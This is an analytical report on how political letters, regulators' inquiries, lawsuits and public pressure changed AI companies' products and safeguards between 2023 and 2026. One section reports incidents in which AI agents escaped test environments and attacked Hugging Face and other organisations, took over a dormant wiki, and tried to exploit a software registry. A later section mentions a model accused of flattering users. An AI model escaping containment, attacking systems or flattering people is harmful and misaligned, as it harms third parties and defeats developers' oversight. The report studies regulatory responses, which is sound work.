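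The improvement was also uneven. *Gemini 3.1 Pro aces benchmarks, I suppose*, a review of Google's next model, called the model's February 2026 card "thin". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages, with separate parts on independent testing for several kinds of risk. It is dated October, so it followed the model's first limited release on 30 September. However, the parliamentarians' definition of deployment depended on public access, and AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was still withholding the model from the public on that date.

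### What the successful letters had in common

The changes that letters probably caused cost the companies little. The costs in this table are rough judgements, since none of the companies published figures.

| Change | Likely cost to the company | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Google removes Gemma from AI Studio | Low, since the API and downloads stayed available | Inferred cause |
| Google names three testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Very low | Inferred cause |
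| Google publishes Gemini 3's safety report on launch day | Moderate, since a late report could delay a launch | Coincidence in time |
| OpenAI agrees to government testing before release | Moderate, since testing takes time and may reveal faults | Coincidence in time |
| Meta restricts its next Llama model | High | No such change |

The senders' formal power does not explain which letters got results. Blumenthal and Hawley led the relevant subcommittee and could cite a consent decree, but Meta's next model was more open than the last. The British signatories had no formal power over Google, but they obtained a disclosure that Google had refused to give a journalist.

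Publicity probably helped, since Fox News and TIME each obtained one of the successful letters before other outlets did. But press attention was not enough, because VentureBeat also promptly covered the unsuccessful LLaMA letter. In the successful cases, the company faced a simple, embarrassing point about a named product. It was easy to understand that Gemma's output had described a crime that never happened, and Google could hardly claim that outsiders had checked Gemini 2.5 Pro while refusing to name them. Meta and OpenAI received long lists of policy questions, which are easier to answer in general terms.

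Four letters are too few to establish a rule, especially since ignored letters get less coverage, but they fit the cost comparison described earlier. Legislators who ask for one specific, inexpensive step have a fair chance of getting it from a company that wants bad press to end. To get a company to give up a model or a business strategy, they will probably need a credible threat of formal action.

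## What have regulators' inquiries changed?

A regulator's questions are harder to ignore than a senator's letter because the regulator can follow them with an order. Since 2023, inquiries in Europe and Asia have delayed AI launches by up to about nine months and kept one app out of a country's app stores for ten weeks. Companies eventually released the products with clearer privacy notices and more user controls, but few of the changes affected the models themselves.

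### How an inquiry works before any ruling

An inquiry usually starts with written questions and a deadline. The regulator might ask which personal data a company used to train its model, or how the company checks users' ages. If the answers are missing or poor, the regulator can make a binding demand, then order the company to stop, then fine it.

Most of the older cases concern data protection, where regulators had these powers long before chatbots existed. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they can stop a company from using people's data and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies must also write an impact assessment before using personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk, so a regulator can easily begin an inquiry by asking whether the company has written one.

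Delaying a launch is often the least expensive response to an inquiry. A company that has not yet launched in a country has no customers there to lose, and it can keep selling the product everywhere else. In the cost comparison described earlier, *C* is only the profit from one region for a few weeks or months. Launching anyway would raise the chance of an order, which would do more damage after launch because it would interrupt a service that people already used. An inquiry can therefore affect when and where a product appears even if the regulator never finds that anyone broke the law.

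The GDPR gives the lead role to the authority in the country where a company has its main European base. For Google and Meta, this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). OpenAI had no European base in early 2023, so any national authority could act alone against it.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a software bug had exposed the titles of some ChatGPT users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, produced false information about people, and did not check that users were at least 13.

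The Garante's order was formal action, so it is a useful benchmark for what informal inquiries achieve. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and began negotiating. The Garante published its conditions for lifting the order on 12 April, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after the block began.

By then OpenAI had published a fuller privacy notice and created a form that let people across Europe, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data for training. Returning Italian users had to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent, and new users had to enter a date of birth, though a child could pass either check by lying. The Garante also told OpenAI to plan a stronger age-verification system and introduce it by the end of September.

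The complaint about false information led to the weakest remedy. People could ask OpenAI to delete false statements about themselves, but the company said correcting them was technically impossible at the time. Overall, the order changed the model much less than the service around it. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over the same affair. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

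### Ireland's questions about Bard and Meta AI

Google's chatbot Bard opened in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and in about 180 countries and territories in May, but not in the EU. In June, Google told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to launch Bard in the EU within days. The DPC said publicly on 13 June that it had received neither a detailed briefing nor an impact assessment, and that Bard would not launch that week.

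Bard reached the EU on 13 July. The DPC said that Google had first made several changes, particularly to user information and controls, and had agreed to report back after three months. Google said only that it had wanted to talk to regulators and experts before expanding. The claim that the inquiry caused the one-month delay is therefore an inference, but a strong one, because the DPC had named the documents it was missing and Bard launched after it received them. The inquiry does not explain why Google left the EU out in May. Google may have been anticipating similar trouble with regulators, a month after Italy blocked ChatGPT.

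Meta's delay was longer and its admission was clearer. In May 2024 the company told its European users that it would begin training AI models on their public Facebook and Instagram posts on 26 June. It relied on "legitimate interests", a GDPR basis that does not require consent, and people who objected had to fill in a form. The campaign group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries. On 14 June the DPC announced that Meta had paused the plan after intensive talks.

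Meta publicly attributed the delay to a request from the DPC. It also said that without local data it could offer Europeans only a "second-rate experience", so it could not launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe for the time being. The DPC had asked for a pause in training, and Meta itself decided to hold back the assistant. If Meta wanted the DPC to relent, it had some reason to make the consequences of the request look large.

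Meta AI's later launch in the EU suggests that the assistant did not need European users' data. The version released there in March 2025 could only chat in text, and Meta had not trained its model on that data. Meta could therefore have launched a similar product earlier, unless other legal concerns prevented it.

The DPC used the pause to ask the board of European data protection authorities for a common view of AI training. In December 2024 the board said that legitimate interests could be a valid basis if a company passed a test of necessity and balance. Meta started training on European posts on 27 May 2025, more than 11 months later than it first planned. The DPC listed Meta's improvements, including clearer notices, a longer notice period, an easier objection form, and measures to filter the training data and remove identifying details. The filters may have changed the models slightly.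 But Meta kept its central choice to train on people's posts unless they objected.

### India's two-week permission rule

In an advisory on 1 March 2024, India's technology ministry tried to make online platforms get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. It also told platforms to label such models as fallible, make sure the models did not threaten the electoral process, and report what they had done within 15 days.

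The ministry acted a week after a dispute about Google's chatbot Gemini. A user had asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Gemini replied that some experts described his policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the deputy technology minister, said the answer broke Indian law, and Google said it had worked quickly to address the issue.

Founders and investors attacked the advisory as a threat to Indian AI. Chandrasekhar said on 4 March that it applied to large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March, just before the companies' reports were due, the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission rule and the reporting requirement but kept the labels. In this case, most of the pressure that produced a result came from industry.

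One product did change during those two weeks, when Google announced on 12 March that it was restricting Gemini's answers to questions about India's coming election. The restriction fits the advisory's words about elections, but Google had said in December 2023, before the dispute, that it would limit its chatbot's election answers in 2024. The advisory may have brought the Indian restriction forward, but the evidence shows only that the two came close together. Google's quick response to the question about Modi is easier to attribute to the minister's complaint, though that response concerned only one embarrassing answer.

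### South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek

On 31 January 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) wrote to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot had become famous that month, to ask what data it collected and where it sent them. DeepSeek appointed a Korean representative, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and suspended new downloads on 15 February, as the PIPC had recommended. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the chatbot remained available on the website.

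In Italy, by comparison, the Garante questioned DeepSeek on 28 January, and the company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The two regulators work under different laws, but the contrast suggests why a company might prefer to agree to a partial suspension.

The PIPC reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. The data included the text of prompts, which went to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek had stopped sending the prompts on 10 April. It had also published a privacy policy in Korean, begun checking ages, and let users refuse the use of their prompts for training. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after a ten-week pause.

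DeepSeek acknowledged its failings and accepted the recommendation, so this too is a stated cause. Ending the prompt transfers was the most substantial change in any of these cases, because it affected what happened to the words people typed. It was also easy to make, since the PIPC judged the transfers unnecessary for the service.

### The European Commission's questions about escaped agents

The European Commission's 2026 inquiry is about security, and it began only weeks after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains that the AI Act's duties for developers had already applied for a year, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had said in Agence Europe's *40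 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that companies would have to answer its requests for information from August.

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack were built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful, unreleased model (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Anthropic then said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 31 July, senior European Commission officials responded that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*).

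The AI Office, which enforces the Act for the Commission, sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, describes the Office's approach until then as very cooperative. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said she wanted to know how developers stopped people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it. A company that breaks the Act's main rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its yearly turnover.

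Virkkunen did not name the recipients. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Citing that report, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) says that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. The questions covered whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape. It is unclear whether the two companies received their requests in the August round. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) dates the requests to October.

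On 6 December the Commission had not yet opened formal proceedings. A spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, though Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to begin in December or January. Proceedings would expose the companies to new risks but also give them new rights. The procedural rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, let companies see the file and comment on preliminary findings before any fine.

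#### What the companies changed

In mid-September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for disclosing cases of misalignment more quickly, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Commission had warned developers earlier that month to take incident reporting seriously, and the framework fits that demand.

Others are more likely than the Commission to have prompted OpenAI's promise of a disclosure framework. Outside researchers had found that OpenAI's agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there, many of them to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and promised the framework within weeks. It was also facing demands from 15 American states to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework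 within weeks*. Only the timing links the promise to the Commission.

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack. On 18 September Euractiv wrote that the company had reported neither the wiki incident nor one in which, according to researchers, its agents had tried to exploit a flaw in RubyGems, a software registry. OpenAI said it could not confirm the attempt. But in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident but would not say when. The two accounts can both be right if OpenAI filed the report late, which would suggest that publicity or the regulator had prompted it. If OpenAI filed early, it was just following the rules.

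There is no public evidence that Anthropic changed anything because of the Commission's questions. Its delays in November came after Euronews reported the inquiry, but Amodei gave other reasons for them. Neither company has said that the inquiry led it to alter a model or postpone a European launch. They may have strengthened their test environments and described the changes only in their confidential replies, though both had reason to do that as soon as their agents escaped.

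#### Whether the law covers testing

The Commission's leverage depends on whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a system on the market or into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent had entered service by escaping during development.

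A Commission official agreed that the AI Office would not police testing itself. The official thinks the Act becomes enforceable when a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The Act's wording supports Scannell on one point. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that "putting into service" means first use for a system's intended purpose, and nobody intended the agents to attack Hugging Face. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials with human participants and official approval, so the exclusion is unlikely to cover an escape.

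The Commission has two better arguments. First, the exemption protects work on models that are not yet on the market, so it is harder to invoke for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the unreleased model that took part in the same attack. Second, the Commission could focus on the company's duties instead of the test. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A developer that already sells powerful models in Europe has to assess and reduce their risks, and an attack on another company seems relevant to whether it has done so.

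*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that the reporting duty may not cover future incidents. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a company can cooperate with the inquiry while denying that it has to. This weakens the regulatory threat, because a lawsuit over the exemption could delay any order for a long time.

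### Which inquiries changed the product

Sorting the cases by what changed gives a less impressive picture than counting the delays.

| Case | Date or country | Paperwork | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT (formal order) | Offline in Italy for about four weeks | Fuller privacy notice | Objection form and self-declared age checks |
| Ireland and Bard | EU launch delayed by about a month | Clearer information and a later report to the DPC | More user controls |
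| Ireland and Meta | Training delayed by 11 months, assistant held back until March 2025 | Clearer notices and new risk documents | Filtered training data and an easier way to object |
| India's advisory | No known delay | Labels for unreliable models | Election limits on Gemini, probably already planned |
| South Korea and DeepSeek | No new downloads for ten weeks | Korean privacy policy | Prompts no longer sent to ByteDance's affiliate, and a way to refuse training |
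| European Commission, OpenAI and Anthropic | None known | OpenAI's reporting framework, cause uncertain | None known |

The informal inquiries in Ireland and South Korea obtained about as much as Italy's formal order did. The companies all wanted to be in these markets and the regulators could block them, so it mattered little whether the regulators had already issued an order. India is a large market too, but its ministry's demand would have affected every developer with an unfinished model, and the ministry gave way once developers objected.

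Data protection law also limits what these regulators ask for. It lets them demand a legal basis, a notice or a way to object, all of which companies can supply without retraining a model. The Garante raised the problem of false statements, which comes from the model itself, but had to accept deletion on request. The Commission's questions about containment go further, because a good answer would require engineering work to secure the test environment. Outsiders could check that work only if the Commission used its power to send in its own evaluators or published what it found.

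## How did pressure over children's safety change chatbots?

Pressure over children's safety changed chatbots more than the data protection inquiries did. Between August 2025 and January 2026, Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s, OpenAI introduced parental controls and began estimating users' ages, and Meta tightened its chatbot rules and then suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. Families were suing Character.AI and OpenAI at the same time, so political pressure was only part of the reason for these changes. In a 2026 test, several of OpenAI's protections often failed.

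### From the family lawsuits to the Senate hearing

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. Other families later sued as well. On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had taken his own life that April, sued OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times.

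On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's leaked internal rules let its chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the next day. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general warned leading AI companies that they would answer for knowingly harming children. This was a stronger regulatory threat than a letter from a single senator because attorneys general can sue under state consumer protection laws. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to chatbots. They had extra leverage because they were reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure.

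On 11 September, the FTC sent its 6(b) orders about chatbots and children to companies including Alphabet, Snap and xAI. The FTC (2025) asked about testing and about how the companies approved characters, enforced age limits and made money from user engagement. According to Stocktwits' *Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI Among Companies Facing FTC Inquiry*, it also asked about the use of parental controls and how often minors had sexually themed conversations with chatbots. A company with no parental controls would have to admit it in writing, which gave it a reason to introduce some before it replied.

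Five days later, Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on the harm done by chatbots. The same day, OpenAI announced its plan to estimate users' ages, as The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out New Safety Controls for Teen ChatGPT Users* noted.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI made the most drastic change. On 29 October 2025 it said that under-18s would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lowered that limit. They could still use characters to make videos, stories and streams, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*.

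To enforce the ban, Character.AI needs to know who is under 18. According to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*, the company built a model that estimates users' ages partly from the characters they choose to talk to. It combines this with outside identity-checking services such as Persona. TechBriefly (2025) reported that the company may resort to facial recognition or government ID if those methods are inconclusive.

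The first check could miss a teenager with adult tastes, or make an adult who likes characters from school stories show ID. A teenager who borrows a parent's account might never face the second check. Child safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) described questions about the age checks. There seems to be no published independent test of how many minors get past them.

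ID checks also put users' privacy at risk. That same month, the messaging service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age. Character.AI's conversations can be very personal, so a leak that linked them to a real name could do more damage. A company can reduce this risk by having an outside service confirm only that a user is an adult and then delete the document, but users have to trust the service to delete it.

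Another objection is that some teenagers lose a source of comfort. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) cites a 2025 Common Sense Media study in which more than 70% of American teenagers had turned to chatbots for companionship and half used them regularly. A user who depends on a character may be distressed to lose it suddenly, which is a good reason for the gradual reduction. The objection supports ending access carefully and helping users find human support, but it is a weaker argument for keeping the product, because strong attachment to a character was part of the harm that Garcia alleged.

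Character.AI said it banned teens from talking to its chatbots because of feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. But Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, gave more emphasis to the lawsuits. The ban also had a limited effect on the business, as fewer than 10% of users had identified themselves as minors, according to the company. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, says in its guide to the app that the ban has been in force since 25 November 2025. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of the families' lawsuits.

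### OpenAI's parental controls and age prediction

OpenAI launched its parental controls at the end of September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can manage chat history and set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. If automated systems detect signs that the teenager may be in serious danger, trained staff review the case and may alert the parent. The controls don't cover a teenager whose parents never link an account or who opens a second account.

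The FTC's orders can't have caused this decision. OpenAI had said on 26 August, the day the Raines sued and more than two weeks before the orders, that it would introduce parental controls. CBS News' *OpenAI says it is rolling out new safety measures for ChatGPT users* also noted that OpenAI had promised extra protection for teenagers before the FTC acted.

Age prediction, which OpenAI began introducing worldwide in January 2026, is meant to reach teenagers whose parents do nothing. A model estimates a user's age from account age, times of activity, patterns of use, conversation topics and the age the user gave. Users it classifies as under 18 automatically get stricter settings. The hearing may explain why OpenAI announced the system on 16 September, but the company had another reason to build it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* pointed out that OpenAI was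 preparing an "adult mode", which would need a way to keep minors out.

The system at one point classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. TechRadar found that it also classified adults as minors, leaving them stuck in the teenage version and unhappy about giving up private information to get out.

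OpenAI can misclassify fewer minors as adults by misclassifying more adults as minors, or the reverse. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and that the system treats 12% of the minors as adults and wrongly restricts 45 of the 900 adults. All these figures except the 12% are invented, as are those that follow. A more cautious system might let only three minors through but restrict 120 adults, who would all have to prove their age. Better prediction would reduce both errors, but a system that relies on behaviour will always misclassify some people.

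#### Self-harm conversations

Under OpenAI's September plan, ChatGPT would not flirt with teenagers or discuss suicide or self-harm with them. The second rule could leave a teenager who has nobody else to talk to with only a refusal, so its value depends on whether ChatGPT reliably directs the user to a crisis line or another person. Alerts to parents could save a life, but a teenager who fears a parent's reaction may stop confiding in the chatbot and not confide in anyone else.

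OpenAI appears to have improved the model itself. It compared the 15 August and 3 October 2025 versions of GPT-5 on sets of difficult conversations, scoring each version out of 1. The score for handling signs of mental illness rose from 0.273 to 0.926, and the score for avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976. On conversations in which a user expressed an intention to self-harm, the score rose less, from 0.874 to 0.933. OpenAI warned that its error rates did not represent ordinary use, and that the evaluations were new and might change.

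These improvements applied to adults as well as teenagers and came during the controversy over GPT-4o, an earlier model that users and critics had accused of flattering people. OpenAI produced the scores itself, so they are weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

#### The shelved adult mode

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow sexual conversations for verified adults from December. OpenAI postponed the launch to the first quarter of 2026, then put the plan on hold indefinitely that March. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

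Most of the known objections to OpenAI's erotic chatbot came from people close to the company. All eight of its wellbeing advisers warned of emotional dependence and said that minors would almost certainly gain access, Engadget reported. Some staff doubted that the feature served OpenAI's mission, and some investors thought the profit too small to justify the risk to its reputation, according to The Next Web. Engineers also struggled to train models to produce legal sexual content without also producing illegal scenarios. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reported that executives were also cutting projects they saw as peripheral.

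Officials probably had an indirect effect. The age-check errors would have worried investors much less if no attorney general or senator had been watching how OpenAI treated minors. But the FTC's orders and the Senate hearing did not stop OpenAI from announcing adult mode a month later.

### How well ChatGPT for Teens works

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI combined and extended its protections for users aged 13 to 17 under the name ChatGPT for Teens. It added parental alerts about eating disorders, reminders to take breaks, and study features that guide students through a problem instead of giving the answer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) said that the chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings.

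Researchers at Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media, had tested ChatGPT in July and early August. After the launch, they checked that the new settings were active, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which covers more than 4,000 prompts, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s.

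The results varied a lot by protection:

| Protection | Result after the launch |
|---|---|
| Refusing explicit sexual roleplay | Held up |
| Referring users in crisis to help | Missed more than one in four of the referrals that testers judged necessary |
| Handling five especially severe harms | Below the testers' 95% standard on three |
| Alerting parents | No alerts from more than a dozen newly linked accounts, despite explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating |
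| Detecting minors registered as adults | No test account switched to the teenage settings, even after testers said they were 13 |

Testers did receive alerts from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute inferred that the alerts depend on accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is. If that is right, a parent might get no warning when a teenager with no such history suddenly reaches a crisis.

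OpenAI disputed the findings, saying that much of the testing might have taken place before parental controls had finished activating (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). This could explain why older accounts produced alerts and new ones did not, so the results do not show whether the new accounts lacked alerts because of their short history or because of slow activation. Testers could find out by repeating the experiment with linked accounts that are several weeks old but contain only harmless conversations. Slow activation would still be a fault if parents did not know about it, and it does not explain the missed referrals or the failure to recognise minors.

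The before-and-after design also has a weakness, because OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August. A difference between the two rounds may therefore come from the model rather than the new settings. The failures after the launch are still evidence against the product. OpenAI and other technology companies help fund Common Sense Media, but that gives the testers no obvious reason to be harsh.

OpenAI now publishes its own tests for under-18s and describes stricter thresholds for teenagers on sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders and age-restricted goods. But these thresholds protect only the teenagers the system recognises. Elgan (2026) argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that the teenage version proves OpenAI can switch off harmful features and chooses to keep them for adults. This argument is fair for features with no benefit, such as encouraging delusions,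 but less convincing for frank discussion of sex or violence, which adults may have good reasons to want.

### Meta's rules and its pause on AI characters

Meta changed its written rules before any politician intervened. It confirmed that the document Reuters had obtained was genuine, said the passages on romantic talk with children were mistakes, and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. In late August it said it would also train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers, and would limit teenagers' access to some of its AI characters.

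Correcting a rule does not by itself change a model. The document set out which answers staff and contractors should accept when training and reviewing the chatbots, so a model trained under the old version might keep giving the same answers until Meta retrained it or filtered its output. Outsiders could see that Meta had removed the rule, but not how quickly the chatbots' behaviour changed.

In October 2025 Meta announced controls that would let parents switch off private chats with AI characters. On 23 January, before these controls were available, Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026) reported that Meta would suspend all teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready. *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) reported that this version would keep to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies. Meta set no date for the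 new version's release.

The pause covers users who gave a teenager's date of birth and those whom Meta's system suspects of lying about their age, so it can fail in the same ways as OpenAI's age prediction. Teenagers can also still use Meta AI, the company's general assistant, and a lonely teenager can confide in an assistant even if it has no invented personality.

A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company paused teenagers' access because it was developing new characters for everyone and did not want to build parental controls twice. That explains why Meta did not add controls to the old characters, but not why it withdrew them from teenagers, who had been using them without such controls for months. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) reported the decision alongside investigations by the FTC and the Texas attorney general,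 and New Mexico's child safety trial against Meta, which was due to begin in early February. Meta's lawyers had been trying to keep evidence about its chatbots out of that trial.

In July 2026 Meta began alerting parents when teenagers had conversations with its assistant about suicide or self-harm (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*). In October it extended parental supervision to the Meta AI app worldwide. Parents can see the topics of a teenager's chats but not the conversations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). This protects some of the teenager's privacy, but parents may not be able to tell from a broad label whether a conversation about health concerned a school project or an eating disorder.

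### Lawsuits, state laws and political pressure

The timing of the family lawsuits helps separate their effect from that of politics. Character.AI had been in court for a year before it ended open-ended chat, and had until then taken only smaller steps, such as a separate model for teenagers. By October 2025 it also faced the FTC's orders and pressure from the attorneys general. On 28 October, the day before its announcement, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Political pressure therefore probably helped move the company from limited safeguards to ending open-ended chat. The bill is unlikely to have prompted the decision overnight, but the company may have known it was coming. Families had also filed new suits that September, so the legal threat had grown too.

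State laws explain less of the change, because companies did more than the laws required. New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a similar law, SB 243, on 13 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. For users a company knows are minors, it also requires a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

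Neither law required Character.AI to end open-ended chat, OpenAI to estimate ages or Meta to withdraw its characters. California's extra duties apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor, so companies have little reason to check users' ages. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. The laws' requirements most closely match smaller features, such as ChatGPT's crisis referrals and the break reminders in ChatGPT for Teens, although OpenAI had introduced break reminders for all users in August 2025, before Newsom signed California's law.

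The grades below measure only the evidence that officials, legislators or the press caused each change.

| Change | Grade | Main rival cause |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | Stated cause | Family lawsuits |
| OpenAI introduces parental controls | Coincidence in time | The Raine lawsuit |
| OpenAI introduces age prediction | Coincidence in time | The Raine lawsuit and plans for adult mode |
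| OpenAI shelves adult mode | Coincidence in time | Advisers, investors and technical problems |
| Meta removes its rules on romantic chats | Inferred cause, from press questions | None as strong |
| Meta pauses teenagers' access to AI characters | Coincidence in time | The New Mexico trial |

OpenAI's low grades may understate the influence of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both could have obstructed the company's restructuring, and their private discussions with it may have affected its plans. The lawsuits and the political pressure also reinforced each other. Parents who had sued testified in the Senate, and the publicity made it easier for officials to act.

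### The states' suits against OpenAI

In 2026 several states went from sending letters to filing lawsuits. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and on 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own courts. They accuse it of breaking consumer protection laws by presenting ChatGPT as safe while it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

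OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system could be perfect, and that it would keep adding safeguards. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reported that the company also wanted states to work on rules for the whole industry and "not just one company". That last point has some force, since a court order against OpenAI would not bind its rivals, and teenagers could easily switch to their chatbots, but it does not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled its own users.

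The suits may be partly out of date. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) noted that all the incidents in the suits may have happened before OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous, and Common Sense Media's results, published a week before the suits, give that doubt some support.

In August 2026, Meta settled similar suits with nearly every state for $18 billion and agreed to stronger child safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. The coalition against OpenAI is much smaller, and seven of its eight attorneys general are Republicans, so it has less leverage unless more states join. Its legal argument could still affect how OpenAI describes its safeguards. Consumer protection law penalises misleading claims, so parental alerts that fail are a greater legal risk if the company has advertised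 them. OpenAI could reduce that risk by making the alerts work or, at lower cost, by promising less.

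## How did public controversies change image, video and chat products?

Public controversies changed AI products faster than the lawsuits and inquiries over children's safety did. In six disputes between 2024 and 2026, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic made their main concession less than three weeks after their first response, and sometimes within a day. They could move this quickly because they mostly switched a feature off, narrowed it or restored an older version. Public pressure sometimes worked against caution, leading OpenAI to bring back a chatbot model it considered harmful to some users and Anthropic to give up a hidden safeguard.

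| Dispute | First response | Main concession | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images of people | 21 February 2024: promise of better images | 22 February: pause | 1 |
| Sora 2 | 3 October 2025: more control for copyright owners | 20 October: stronger protection for performers | 17 |
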